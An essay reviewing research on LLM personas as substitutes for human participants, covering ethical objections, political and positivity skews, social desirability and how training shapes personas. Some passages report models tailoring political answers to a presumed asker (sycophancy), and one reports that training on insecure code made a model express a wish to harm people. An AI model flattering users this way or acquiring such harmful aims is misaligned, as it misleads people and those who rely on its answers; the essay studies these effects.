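Small children and frail older people are hard to interview, so it is tempting to use personas in their place. In *LLM-Based Multi-Agent System for Simulating and Analyzing Marketing and Consumer Behavior* (2025), a simulated seven-year-old asked for coffee when tired. The elderly personas barely differed from the middle-aged ones and rarely mentioned their health. These are the researchers' own observations, and they did not compare the personas with real people.

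*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports the opposite error. Among 600 generated personas, extraversion and openness fell much more sharply with age than they do among real people. The two results are compatible, since a personality test and a shopping simulation may bring out different assumptions about old age. Neither result shows whether a persona can accurately describe what an 80-year-old needs from a bus service.

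Earlier work gives some reason for doubt. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) points out that in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, people over 65 were among the groups that models' default answers represented worst. The earlier paper did not test whether naming an age group in the prompt would help.

### What would a perfect persona leave out?

Wang and colleagues argue that inaccurate personas are unjust as well as misleading, because they continue a history of outsiders speaking for marginalized groups. Some researchers, for example, have blindfolded sighted people instead of working with blind people. This gives a false picture of blindness, because someone who has just put on a blindfold doesn't deal with the world as a blind person does. It also treats blind people's knowledge as dispensable. Philosophers call this an epistemic injustice, meaning a wrong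 done to someone as a source of knowledge.

On this view, the harm is greatest when only a member of the group can give a true answer to the question, such as what it is like to be a woman in America. Wang and colleagues think the harm is smaller for tasks like labeling offensive messages, where identity matters less.

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) makes a different argument, about participation. It examines 16 proposals for replacing human participants with AI, including three commercial products. Fourteen promised to be faster, eight to cut costs, eight to make data more diverse, and six to protect participants from harm. Some obstacles to replacing participants are practical, such as outdated training data and poor coverage of minority opinions, and better models might overcome them.

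They argue that other obstacles would remain, because participation is meant to give people power. Participants can withhold information, withdraw, complain or resist, and they can report unethical conduct to a regulator or a journalist. Replacing them with a model gives control to the model's developers. Agnew and colleagues also argue that researchers interpret an answer by imagining themselves in the participant's place, which they can't credibly do with a language model.

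Suppose the landlord had tenant personas that answered every question exactly as the tenants would. The landlord would no longer have a false picture of the tenants, so much of the argument from injustice would no longer apply. The argument about interpretation would also be weaker. If the personas had a long record of matching the tenants, the landlord could rely on them as people rely on a thermometer, without imagining anyone's point of view. But only the tenants could supply that record, and the landlord would have to keep asking them, because people change their minds, sometimes as a result of being consulted.

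The argument about power would still hold. The personas could predict that the tenants would refuse to move out, but only the tenants could actually refuse. Similarly, doctors may act on what an unconscious patient would probably have wanted, but they have to ask a conscious patient, however well they can predict the answer.

Perfect accuracy could even make the problem of consent worse. Sophia, another researcher in the study by Kapania and colleagues, had interviewed a gig worker who seemed to know more about a sensitive practice than he was comfortable saying. An accurate persona of him might leave out the same information, and Sophia would learn nothing new, or it might reveal what he had chosen to keep private. Some of the researchers also objected that people who post their experiences online have not agreed to their use in simulated interviews.

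In *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?*, Lammons, Wallis and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers would also lose out if AI replaced patients, even if it became much more reliable, because researchers learn from working with patients, who can change the research question itself. Three of the four work in patient involvement in British health research, and the fourth is a member of the public. Some of the learning might survive with a perfect persona, which would challenge the question as a patient would, but the working relationship and the patient's share in the decision would be lost.

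None of this rules out every persona. Communities often let others, such as elected politicians and tenants' associations, speak for them. This is acceptable largely because members can choose and replace their representatives. Agnew and colleagues propose giving participants similar control over AI substitutes. Participants would first say whether they wanted to give up their role. They would also help set the agenda, monitor whether the substitutes expressed their concerns, and have ways to seek redress. This would answer much of the objection about power, but it would bring back much of the work that the personas were supposed to save.

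### When nobody else would be asked

Many organizations consult nobody, and a persona might at least alert them to a concern they overlooked. Wang and colleagues accept that personas may have a place in pilot studies, or where consulting people would cost too much or expose them to distressing material. Lammons and colleagues report a similar defense of Panelyze, a system that uses Anthropic's Claude to simulate panels of patients. Steele and colleagues, who created Panelyze, mostly present it as a first pass before meetings with real people.

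Henri's interviews give this defense some support. A designer who had never visited a care home could have learned from his persona that residents resent having no say in their daily routine. That is useful, but the designer could also have read it in an article about care homes. None of these studies counted how many real concerns missed by planners the personas raised, or compared the result with an hour of reading a patient forum.

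The available evidence suggests that personas are better at repeating familiar concerns than at finding unexpected ones. Daria's drivers were satisfied with their information, which surprised her, while her personas agreed with what she expected. The disabled personas neglected jobs and money, even though a planner could have found those concerns on Reddit.

A persona's objections are much more informative than its approval. If a simulated wheelchair user points out that the new entrance has a step, the architect can check. The architect learns very little if the persona has no complaints, because personas tend to accept the premise of a question and too rarely admit that they don't understand something.

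The case for personas is stronger when an interview could hurt someone. Agnew and colleagues concede that the technical weaknesses of current models don't defeat this argument, since a researcher might accept worse data to spare people harm. One researcher in Kapania and colleagues' study suggested simulating members of hate groups, whom she didn't feel safe interviewing. Another preferred to work with members of the community on painful subjects such as discrimination and learn how to discuss them.

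Cheap personas could also lead organizations to consult real people less often. Wang and colleagues quote Geddes's warning that once prediction is cheap, letting people decide for themselves "will feel increasingly costly." Lammons and colleagues describe a British health service short of money and staff, where a simulated panel could easily appeal because it saves money. Neither paper shows that personas have already replaced a real consultation.

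The risk is hardest to judge for the people Panelyze is meant to help include, who are usually missing from patient panels. They may be consulted so rarely now that they have few consultations to lose. But many of them have probably also written little of the text that models learn from, so a persona is likely to be least reliable for the people a planner has never met.

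## Are personas kinder, happier or more liberal than real people?

The disabled personas that wrote about "inclusion" and "journey" were more cheerful than real disabled people on Reddit. A persona may also give socially approved answers, such as claiming never to lose its temper, or express political views to the left of the people it represents. These skews are easy to confuse, but a persona can have one without the others. For example, a cheerful persona can favor closing the border.

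### Cheerful biographies

The Bangladeshi study *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* also compared the words that people and personas used. The personas used "harmony," "freedom" and "support" more often than the human respondents did, and "violence," "corruption" and "criticism" less often.

A model can also make a persona cheerful earlier, when it writes the persona's biography. Census data includes people's age, sex and race but not their hobbies or opinions, so researchers often have a model invent the rest. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) tested how this affects simulated opinions by comparing four kinds of personas, each with more of its description written by the model than the last.

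1. Meta personas contain only census characteristics.
2. Objective personas add facts such as income, education and marital status, which the model picks from fixed options.
3. Subjective personas add personality, political views and religion, mostly in the model's own words.
4. Generative personas have a description that the model writes freely.

The personas then voted in simulated American presidential elections. For 2024, the meta personas came closest to the real result. The votes moved further left as the personas included more model-written detail, and with the generative personas, which had the most, the Democrats won every state. In the real election, Donald Trump won 31 of the 50 states.

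Li and Yao (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1*, reused some of these personas, 1,000 from each of nine states, with GPT-4.1, a newer model whose training data ended before the election. With meta personas, the model picked the right winner in eight states. Switching to objective personas reduced that to five and raised the Democratic share in all nine.

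The meta personas got eight out of nine results right, but their votes were far too uniform. In California, 98.2% voted for Kamala Harris and none for Trump, while the real shares were 58.7% and 38.5%. GPT-4.1 also exaggerated the Republican majority in Wyoming, so this is caricature more than a liberal lean. The errors consistently went in one direction only when the personas included model-written details.

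The model may have invented details that are typical of Democrats, or GPT-4.1 may vote Democratic more often whenever it gets more detail. Li and Yao leave both possibilities open. They also note that the original personas became more positive as the model wrote more of them, but this doesn't show that cheerful biographies caused the Democratic votes, because both could come from the same model's tendencies.

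Li and Yao also had GPT-4.1 write conversations among three subjective personas at a time. In their judgment, introverts and extroverts spoke the same way, and the personas rarely expressed any emotion other than optimism.

### How far left are the models?

Much of the debate about political lean goes back to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, in which Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers to Pew opinion polls with those of different groups of Americans. They measured similarity by how far one set of answers would have to move along the scale to match the other. Suppose a model always answers 1 on a five-point scale, while half of a group answers 1 and half answers 3. Half the model's answers would have to move two of the four possible steps, so the distance is 0.25 and the similarity is 0.75. By this measure, leading models were closer to educated liberals than to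 the general public.

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) repeated the comparison with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57 to 63% of 1,540 questions. Törnberg and Schimmel then took the 500 questions that divided the parties most and added a sentence about who was asking, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

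| Person asking | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not identified | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

All six models reversed their liberal lean when the asker claimed to be a Republican. In a follow-up with 30 questions, Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer an unidentified asker wanted to hear, and the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. They accept that the default lean is real but conclude that part of it comes from the models tailoring their answers to a presumed liberal researcher.

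In these tests, the prompt told the model who was asking and gave it no persona. Other studies suggest that telling the model it is a conservative can also shift its answers. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), descriptions of right-wing authoritarian personas moved every model in the intended direction, usually further than left-libertarian descriptions did. However, *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work by Pit and colleagues in which models often gave left-leaning answers even to prompts meant to evoke conservative ones.

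Newer models may be more flexible. *POW* (2025) found that later models had default positions further to the left but would express a wider range of positions. A model's default position is therefore a poor guide to how well it can play a conservative when the prompt clearly asks for one.

The model's default leaning matters more when the prompt leaves the persona's politics open. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (Kang, 2026) found that 97% of politically moderate Korean personas voted for progressive candidates under a plain prompt. Kang reduced this to 59%, partly by telling the model that moderates were equally likely to vote for either camp. This made the forecast more accurate, but it also gave the model much of the answer it was supposed to predict.

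In Kang's simulation of the 2025 presidential election, Qwen3 erred by 11.8 percentage points in the progressive direction, while EXAONE, a South Korean model, erred by 17.2 points in the conservative direction. Both models used personas from the same census data, so the choice of model determined which side benefited.

Other studies find little or no liberal lean:

- In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), most models agreed most with two Swiss parties of the center and center-right, not with the Social Democrats or Greens. Grok voted yes in only three of 48 referendums, which the researchers attribute to an aversion to change rather than to ideology.
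- *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) simulated the 2021 Czech parliamentary election with profiles of real voters. The best results were about as accurate as late opinion polls, although the models may have known the outcome from training.

American readers still notice a liberal lean in models' default answers. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 participants rated answers to political questions, and liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did for every model except Grok. This lean is well established for default answers to American questions, but it is much less predictable for personas outside the United States and for personas whose politics the prompt specifies.

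### Socially desirable answers

People often make themselves look better than they are on personality questionnaires, and models do something similar. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found this by varying how many questions a model saw at once. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), the models' answers made them look more extraverted and less neurotic. The review also cites work in which models avoided endorsing values such as hedonism when asked directly but revealed them in answers to indirect questions.

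These models were describing themselves. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, instead gave nine models 50 personas with assigned personality scores. The models filled in a questionnaire twice as each persona, once honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the answers became much more flattering the second time. The shift was much smaller when the models had to choose between two equally flattering statements.

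This shows how easily a persona can fake a good personality when told to, but not how much it does so otherwise. Okada and colleagues also compared the answers with the assigned scores, but they used correlations, which would miss a skew that all the personas shared.

Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, measured the skew more directly. They gave 5,441 personas characteristics drawn from a 2020 American election survey and asked the personas about topics such as refugees, health insurance and gun regulation. For nine questions, the researchers judged one end of the answer scale to be more socially acceptable. They calculated a score from −1 to 1 for how far the personas leaned toward that end compared with the survey's respondents.

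The average was +0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B, +0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini and +0.12 for Llama 3.1 70B. The larger Llama's average was low partly because errors in opposite directions canceled out. Its personas were more positive about racial diversity than the real respondents were, but less supportive of gay marriage.

The acceptable answer was also the more left-wing one on all nine questions, so these averages could reflect a preference for left-wing answers as much as for acceptable ones. Drug addiction and gender roles best separate the two explanations, because they divided left and right only weakly. On drug addiction, GPT-4.1-mini and the larger Llama both leaned toward the acceptable answer. On gender roles, the gap was +0.24 for the smaller Llama and +0.05 for the larger one, but negative for GPT-4.1-mini. This is some evidence that models favor acceptable answers for reasons other than politics,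 though two questions are too few to be sure.

Techniques that help people answer frankly did not reliably reduce the gap. Neutral questions about what "this respondent" would think reduced the average size of the gap for the smaller Llama and GPT-4.1-mini but increased it for the larger Llama. A preamble promising not to judge the answers increased GPT-4.1-mini's gap.

Real people also hide unpopular opinions from surveys, so a persona that matches survey answers may still be kinder than real people are. Social scientists get around this by describing an invented person and varying several details at once, which makes it less obvious what they are testing. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) ran four such experiments on people and on eleven open models. In one, German participants imagined being landlords and rated how likely they were to invite an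 applicant to a viewing. On a five-point scale, they rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men who weren't trans. The instruction-tuned models rated trans women the same as those men or up to 0.15 points higher.

Llama 3.1 70B rated trans women 0.18 points lower before that training and 0.05 points higher after it, which suggests the training suppressed the prejudice. Mistral 7B, however, favored trans women even before the training. Weeber and colleagues also found that models with instruction training still relied on stereotypes in other tests, for example when a question didn't give enough information to answer it. They suspect that words such as "trans" trigger an approving response. The models answered without personas, so a persona of a prejudiced landlord might behave differently.

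### Personas that are too wicked

A prompt that explicitly asks for a bad person can produce the opposite skew. A 2026 study by Wubuli and colleagues in *Ethics & Behavior* compared 404 people in China with 2,092 responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek. *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality*, a Beautiful Minds essay by one of the creators of a scale used in the study, describes the results.

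The study covered four "dark" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and sadism) and three "light" ones (humanism, faith in humanity and Kantianism, which here means treating people as ends in themselves). People and personas responded to moral dilemmas, and the analysis separately measured their sensitivity to consequences, their sensitivity to moral norms and their general preference for doing nothing.

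Real people who scored higher on Machiavellianism or sadism were less sensitive to norms, and those who scored higher on Kantianism were more sensitive. The personas showed the same pattern, but the dark personas' sensitivity to norms was close to zero, meaning that whether an action broke a moral rule hardly affected their answers.

Some of this gap is expected, because the prompts asked for people with strong dark traits and few of the 404 participants would have been that extreme. But that doesn't explain why all four dark traits produced nearly the same answers, even though the prompts explained how they differ. The light traits were just as hard to tell apart, so the models seem to have portrayed generically bad or good people instead of the specific traits.

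An earlier Chinese study by Jiao, Li and colleagues (2025), *When AI “possesses” personality*, was more positive. It compared 370 people with 4,832 responses from GPT-4 and ERNIE 4.0. Jiao, Li and colleagues concluded that the models could successfully play different levels of good and evil, and that good traits mattered more than evil ones to how closely the models resembled people. In both studies, models played bad people when told to, but Wubuli and colleagues' results suggest that the portrayal is crude.

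### What happens to harsh moral views

Most people with harsh moral views are not cruel. A retributivist, for example, believes murderers deserve to suffer even if punishing them prevents no further crime. Many religious believers think that only members of their own faith will be saved. A faithful persona has to state such views as a sincere adherent would, without softening them or making the speaker cruel.

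*PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in role-played scenarios, where they averaged 16.4 out of 20 on liberal traits and 9.34 on conservative ones. They scored especially low on deference to authority (6.14) and attachment to tradition (7.12), which are central to many religious and conservative moral outlooks. Together with Chapala's and Weeber's results, these scores suggest that punitive and exclusionary views will be too rare among personas unless the prompt asks for them. This is an inference, because none of these studies counted how often such views appear among personas and among real adherents of a moral or religious outlook.

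Personas may also give up their positions too easily. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested 13 models without assigned personas. The median rate at which they took the user's side was 50.0% when users asked for the model's opinion and 78.9% when users argued for their own. Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly kept their positions.

*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) is the closest test with personas. Models played real politicians, and they showed a center-left lean both in their votes and in how well the personas kept to their positions after reading invented debates that argued against those positions. Right-wing personas were apparently easier to talk out of their views. Li and Yao saw something similar when GPT-4.1 wrote a conversation about the treatment of transgender people, in which one persona raised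 concerns and the other two quickly dismissed them.

In a debate about prison sentences, a reformer might argue that long sentences don't deter crime. A real retributivist could accept this and still defend long sentences, because retributivism doesn't justify punishment by deterrence. A persona that instead agrees to put rehabilitation first concedes needlessly, and the audience may conclude that retributivists have no answer. No study here compares how often personas and real adherents concede in moral debates, so the size of this problem is unknown.

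Writing the harsh view into the prompt will probably make the persona express it, since models do follow explicit descriptions of right-wing and even wicked personas. But then whoever wrote the prompt has decided how harsh the persona should be, so its answers can't show how many real adherents hold views that harsh.

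## Why do models misrepresent the people they voice?

A language model could misrepresent the people it voices because of any stage of its training, the way its words are picked, or the wording of the persona prompt. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but isn't yet a chatbot. Developers then train it to follow instructions and usually add preference tuning, which shifts it toward answers that human or machine raters prefer. When someone uses the finished model, software picks each word from the probabilities the model calculates, a step called decoding.

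Wang and colleagues argue that misportrayal and flattening both result from pretraining, the way almost all models learn from text. They trace misportrayal to the text itself and flattening to the rule that scores the model's predictions. They argue that newer models that learn the same way will therefore have the same faults.

### Text that doesn't identify its author

Most text on the web doesn't state its author's race, gender or disabilities. A blind woman's post about taxes usually gives no sign that she is blind, so a model can't learn from it what blind people think about taxes. But a sighted journalist's article about blind people may use the word "blind" in every paragraph. If outsiders wrote 70% of the passages that mention a group, even a perfect predictor of text would often sound like an outsider when a prompt names that group.

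This explanation fits the two groups that models represented poorly on both kinds of question in the study by Wang and colleagues, non-binary people and people with impaired vision. Both groups are often discussed in public, so outsiders write about them a lot. But the researchers proposed the explanation after seeing the results, and they did not measure how much of the text about each group its members wrote.

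Their experiment with names is a better test, and the Black personas improved, as this explanation predicts. But using a name also removes the explicit label, and removing the label could have helped for a different reason, discussed below.

### Does the training rule remove variety?

Wang and colleagues argue that models flatten groups because the usual scoring rule, cross-entropy, rewards a model for producing the more likely answer. This part of the argument doesn't work as stated, because cross-entropy scores the probabilities a model assigns to all the possible answers, and a model scores best when its probabilities match the real ones.

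If a share *p* of people gives each answer and the model assigns it a probability *q*, the average loss is −Σ *p* log *q*. A lower loss is better. Suppose that 60% of a group answers yes to a question and 40% answers no:

| Model's probabilities (yes/no) | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.673 |
| 80/20 | 0.778 |
| 99/1 | 1.848 |
| 100/0 | infinite |

The rule therefore penalizes a model for neglecting the minority. Pretraining could still produce flat personas if the text is less varied than the people it describes. For example, if most articles about being non-binary focus on pronouns, a model that matches those articles perfectly will focus on pronouns too. Training on more varied text could fix this without a new scoring rule.

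Wang and colleagues tested four models, all of which had further training after pretraining. Without a base model, their experiments can't show whether variety disappears during pretraining. The developers of one model, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, had removed moralizing answers from its training examples. Its answers were still less varied than people's, which suggests that safety training isn't the only cause.

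### From 60/40 to 80/20

Decoding, the step that picks the output from the model's probabilities, can remove variety even if those probabilities are exactly right. Shi and Haupt's study of philosophers used a temperature of 0, at which the software always picks the most likely option, so a 60/40 split becomes 100/0. At any higher temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power of 1/*T*, rescales the results to add up to 1 and picks at random in those proportions. A temperature of 1 therefore leaves the 60/40 split unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, giving 0.36 and 0.16, or about 69/31 after rescaling.

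Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 1 in their main experiments, so decoding can't explain the flattening they found.

Preference tuning changes the probabilities themselves. A common form rewards the model for answers that raters like and penalizes it for moving away from its earlier probabilities. The best compromise multiplies the earlier probability of each answer by exp(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the reward for yes exceeds the reward for no by *β*, the odds of a yes are multiplied by *e*, or about 2.72. Odds of 1.5, a 60/40 split, rise to 4.08, or about 80/20.

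| What happens to a 60/40 split | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| Preference tuning, temperature 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Preference tuning, temperature 0.5 | 94% | 6% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

The factor of *e* is only an illustration, since the real effect depends on the rewards and the penalty. Raising the temperature is a poor remedy, because in this example turning 80/20 back into 60/40 would take a temperature of about 3.5, and GPT-4 was already writing nonsense at 1.4.

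Preference tuning can also favor the minority's answer. Suppose that 60% of a group finds life hard and 40% finds it easy, and that raters prefer the cheerful answer by the same margin. After tuning, 36% of the personas find life hard and 64% find it easy. They disagree about as much as the people do, but the majority answer has changed. The same kind of training could therefore cause flattening on one question and a positivity skew on another.

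### What SimBench measures

The broadest evidence on tuning comes from SimBench, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues that combines 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries. The tasks include opinion polls, personality tests, moral dilemmas, choices between lotteries, factual puzzles and ratings of jokes. Each test case describes a group to the model and compares the model's distribution of answers with the group's real one. Of these cases, 7,167 cover the general population of a dataset and 6,343 cover narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49.

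The score is based on the distance between the predicted and true distributions, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the two to match. If a model predicts 80/20 and the truth is 60/40, the distance is 0.20. The benchmark divides this distance by the average distance in that dataset for a guess that gives every option the same probability. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model that does no better than this guess averages 0.

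With an average guessing distance of 0.335, as in the general-population cases, the 80/20 prediction scores about 40. A 50/50 guess scores 70 on this question because it is only 0.10 from the truth, while a 100/0 prediction scores −19. When people are divided, a vague prediction can therefore beat an overconfident one, even if the overconfident one correctly identifies the majority.

Hu and colleagues tested 45 models. The newest date from the first half of 2025, so all are now well behind the frontier.

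| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | tuned | 40.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | tuned | 34.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | tuned | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | tuned | 28.4 |
| OLMo 2 32B | base | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | base | 1.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | tuned | −21.4 |

Most of the models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. Larger models did better, but longer reasoning made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower with a reasoning budget (39.5) than without one.

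The five best models scored well on American opinion polls, but on a Machiavellianism questionnaire and on ratings of jokes they did worse than guessing that every answer was equally common. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training suppresses views that conflict with its aims. This is plausible for Machiavellianism but doesn't obviously explain the jokes. GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training generally suppresses unwelcome views.

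### Where tuning helps and where it hurts

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. They grouped the questions by entropy, a measure of disagreement that runs from 0 when everyone gives the same answer to 1 when the answers are evenly split. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of roughly 76/24 on a question with two options. On more divided questions, such as those split 60/40, the base models did better.

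The correlation between entropy and the benefit of tuning was −0.942, but it is this strong because each point is an average over many questions. For a single question, entropy predicts much less reliably whether tuning will help.

Tuning has these opposite effects because it makes a model better at following the prompt but also tends to concentrate its prediction on fewer answers. Following the prompt better helps the model find the answer that most people give. Concentrating the prediction does little harm when people agree, but it leaves out the answers of a large minority when they don't. Hu and colleagues estimated the size of the two effects with a mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate factor, in this case the entropy of the model's predictions.

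- Tuning lowered the entropy of the predictions, which cost 1.74 points.
- All its other effects together added 6.46 points.
- The net gain was 4.72 points.

The net gain explains why the best models on the benchmark are tuned, even though tuning hurts on divisive questions. But the analysis supports a causal conclusion only if nothing else affects both the entropy and the score, and the two kinds of model did different tasks. The researchers read the base models' probabilities for each answer directly, whereas the tuned models had to write what percentage of the group would choose each option. Some of the 6.46 points could come from the change of task.

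The base models may also do well on divisive questions partly because they don't know what people think. Overall, Llama 3.1 70B's base version was barely better than guessing that people split equally among the answers, and that guess does well whenever people are evenly split. So a good result on such questions doesn't prove that a base model knows who disagrees or why.

However, the comparison may understate how much variety tuned models lose when they speak as personas. When Hu and colleagues read the tuned models' answer probabilities directly, every model they checked scored much lower this way than when it wrote out percentages, and many scored far below 0. A tuned model can therefore describe a group's disagreement far better than it can reproduce that disagreement in its own answers.

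Centaur shows that later training need not reduce variety. It is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained further on people's actual choices in psychology experiments. It scored 8.5, compared with 1.2 for the base model, and like the base models it did better where people disagreed. The ordinary tuned version of Llama scored higher, at 16.6, but its tuning improved the answers on which people agreed.

### Does general ability help?

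Among eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.939 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam covering many academic subjects, at 0.71 with popularity among chatbot users, and at 0.48 with scores on a test of competition mathematics. Hu and colleagues conclude that simulating people depends on broad knowledge and reasoning. With only eight models, though, the true correlation with MMLU-Pro could plausibly range from about 0.7 to 0.99. Three of the eight were also Llama models of different sizes, and larger models tend to do better on almost any test.

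Tests of newer models give less reason to expect that general progress will solve the problem:

- In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), versions of GPT-5 averaged 59.9 points, compared with 57.0 for versions of GPT-4.1. Smaller models often beat larger ones, and more reasoning did not help.
- *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) found that a model's general ability had little to do with how well it kept to a persona. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 successfully set up a phone for a persona who distrusted social media, but they installed photo-sharing and public feed apps.
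- *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) compared simulated and real participants in 15 studies. General-purpose models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had errors of 0.125 to 0.164 in their distributions of answers. A specialized model, Chiron, had an error of 0.076.

These results don't necessarily contradict the correlation in SimBench. Stronger models know more, which helps them tell what a group thinks, but playing a member of the group also requires ignoring knowledge that the member lacks. *AgentPersonaBench* describes a model that, while playing an elementary school student, spontaneously solved a problem with formal algebra. A stronger model would be more likely to make that mistake unless its training had also taught it not to use knowledge the student wouldn't have.

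Missing information doesn't fully explain the misrepresentation either. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) tested models on records of real users' behavior. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55, and people who saw the same records did substantially better.

### Group labels as strong cues

SimBench also shows which groups are hardest to simulate. The table gives the average change in score on the same questions when the prompt described a specific group instead of the general population.

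| Groups defined by | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.9 |
| Politics | −5.0 |
| Religion | −4.8 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Education | −2.6 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed most, so these losses are probably larger than they would be on typical questions. Part of the pattern may also come from how much each group differs from the general population. If men and women both answer much like the general population, a model can ignore gender and still match their answers well, but ignoring how often people pray could make its answers much less accurate. The scores don't show whether the models ignored religion or exaggerated its effect.

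Li and colleagues' results on abortion suggest exaggeration, at least for some questions, because any mention of religion pushed GPT-4's personas toward restrictive views. A label could have such a strong effect because people usually mention their own identity only when it matters to their point. Suppose one in fifty posts about immigration by blind people mentions the author's blindness. A model can learn what declared blind authors think about immigration only from that one post in fifty. When a prompt declares that the speaker is blind, the training data therefore support predicting an answer about blindness, although the other 49 posts never mentioned it.

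This would produce caricature even if members of the group had written all of the text, so labeling authors' identities only where they volunteer them wouldn't be enough. Another reason names might work better than labels is that a name indicates race without suggesting that race is relevant to the question.

Labels can affect style as well as opinions. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to comment on a friend's post about moving to a new planet, its replies as a Black woman included "Hey girl!" and "Hey sis," while its replies as a White man included "Hey buddy." Nothing about the post called for a racial style. No experiment has compared labels that writers volunteered with labels that researchers added afterwards. Such a comparison would show how much of the effect comes from writers choosing whether to label themselves.

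### Many characters and one assistant

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops a broader hypothesis, which several earlier writers had proposed, about how models produce characters. To predict the text of a novel or a forum argument, a model needs some representation of the people in it, including what they want and how they talk. Pretraining therefore teaches the model to simulate many characters. Later training selects one of them, a helpful assistant, and refines it.

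Some of the evidence comes from cases where training a model on one task unexpectedly changes its other behavior. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code, its outputs also began to express a wish to harm people. These behaviors have little in common, but a character who would write insecure code might well want to harm people too.

Other evidence comes from the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded these numbers while three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles. They averaged the numbers for each role and looked for the main ways the roles differed. In all three models, the scale on which roles differed most had characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. The default assistant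 was almost at the consultants' end.

Gemma's base model had nearly the same pattern, which suggests that the pattern existed before the later training. The researchers ran the base model on replies that the tuned version had written, so the result shows how the base model represents those characters, not how well it would play them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that internal patterns for character traits form early in pretraining and can still steer the finished model. Later training mostly strengthened or weakened the expression of these traits, and most of the suppression came from preference tuning.

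If this is right, the model may already have learned a usable version of a Kantian or a Catholic, so a persona prompt doesn't have to create one from nothing. The difficulty is getting the model to stop speaking as the assistant. But the learned character may still be inaccurate, since a model that learned about a small religious group only from its critics would have the critics' version to select. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* makes the related suggestion that if a model is trained to adopt an outlook that was rare in its pretraining text, the outlook will carry over poorly to new situations.

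The assistant's traits can also affect text written in someone else's voice. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. On heads, the model would get a harmless probability problem, and on tails it would have to plan the poisoning of a city's water. Asked only to continue the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of this test, the base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%. The assistant's preferences could similarly influence what a persona says about prison or hell.

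### Personas far from the assistant

If the hypothesis is right, models should voice a persona less faithfully the less it resembles the assistant. A patient, moderate hospital consultant should be easy to voice and a zealot hard, since "zealot" was among the roles least similar to the default assistant in Gemma and Llama. When Lu and colleagues pushed base models toward the assistant's end of the scale, the models produced more coaches and consultants and fewer spiritual figures. This might help explain the poor results for religious groups, although ordinary churchgoers differ a lot from spiritual figures such as mystics.

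The closest test, *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), had models play 800 fictional characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels. Judge models deducted points for behavior that didn't fit a character's description.

| Characters | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

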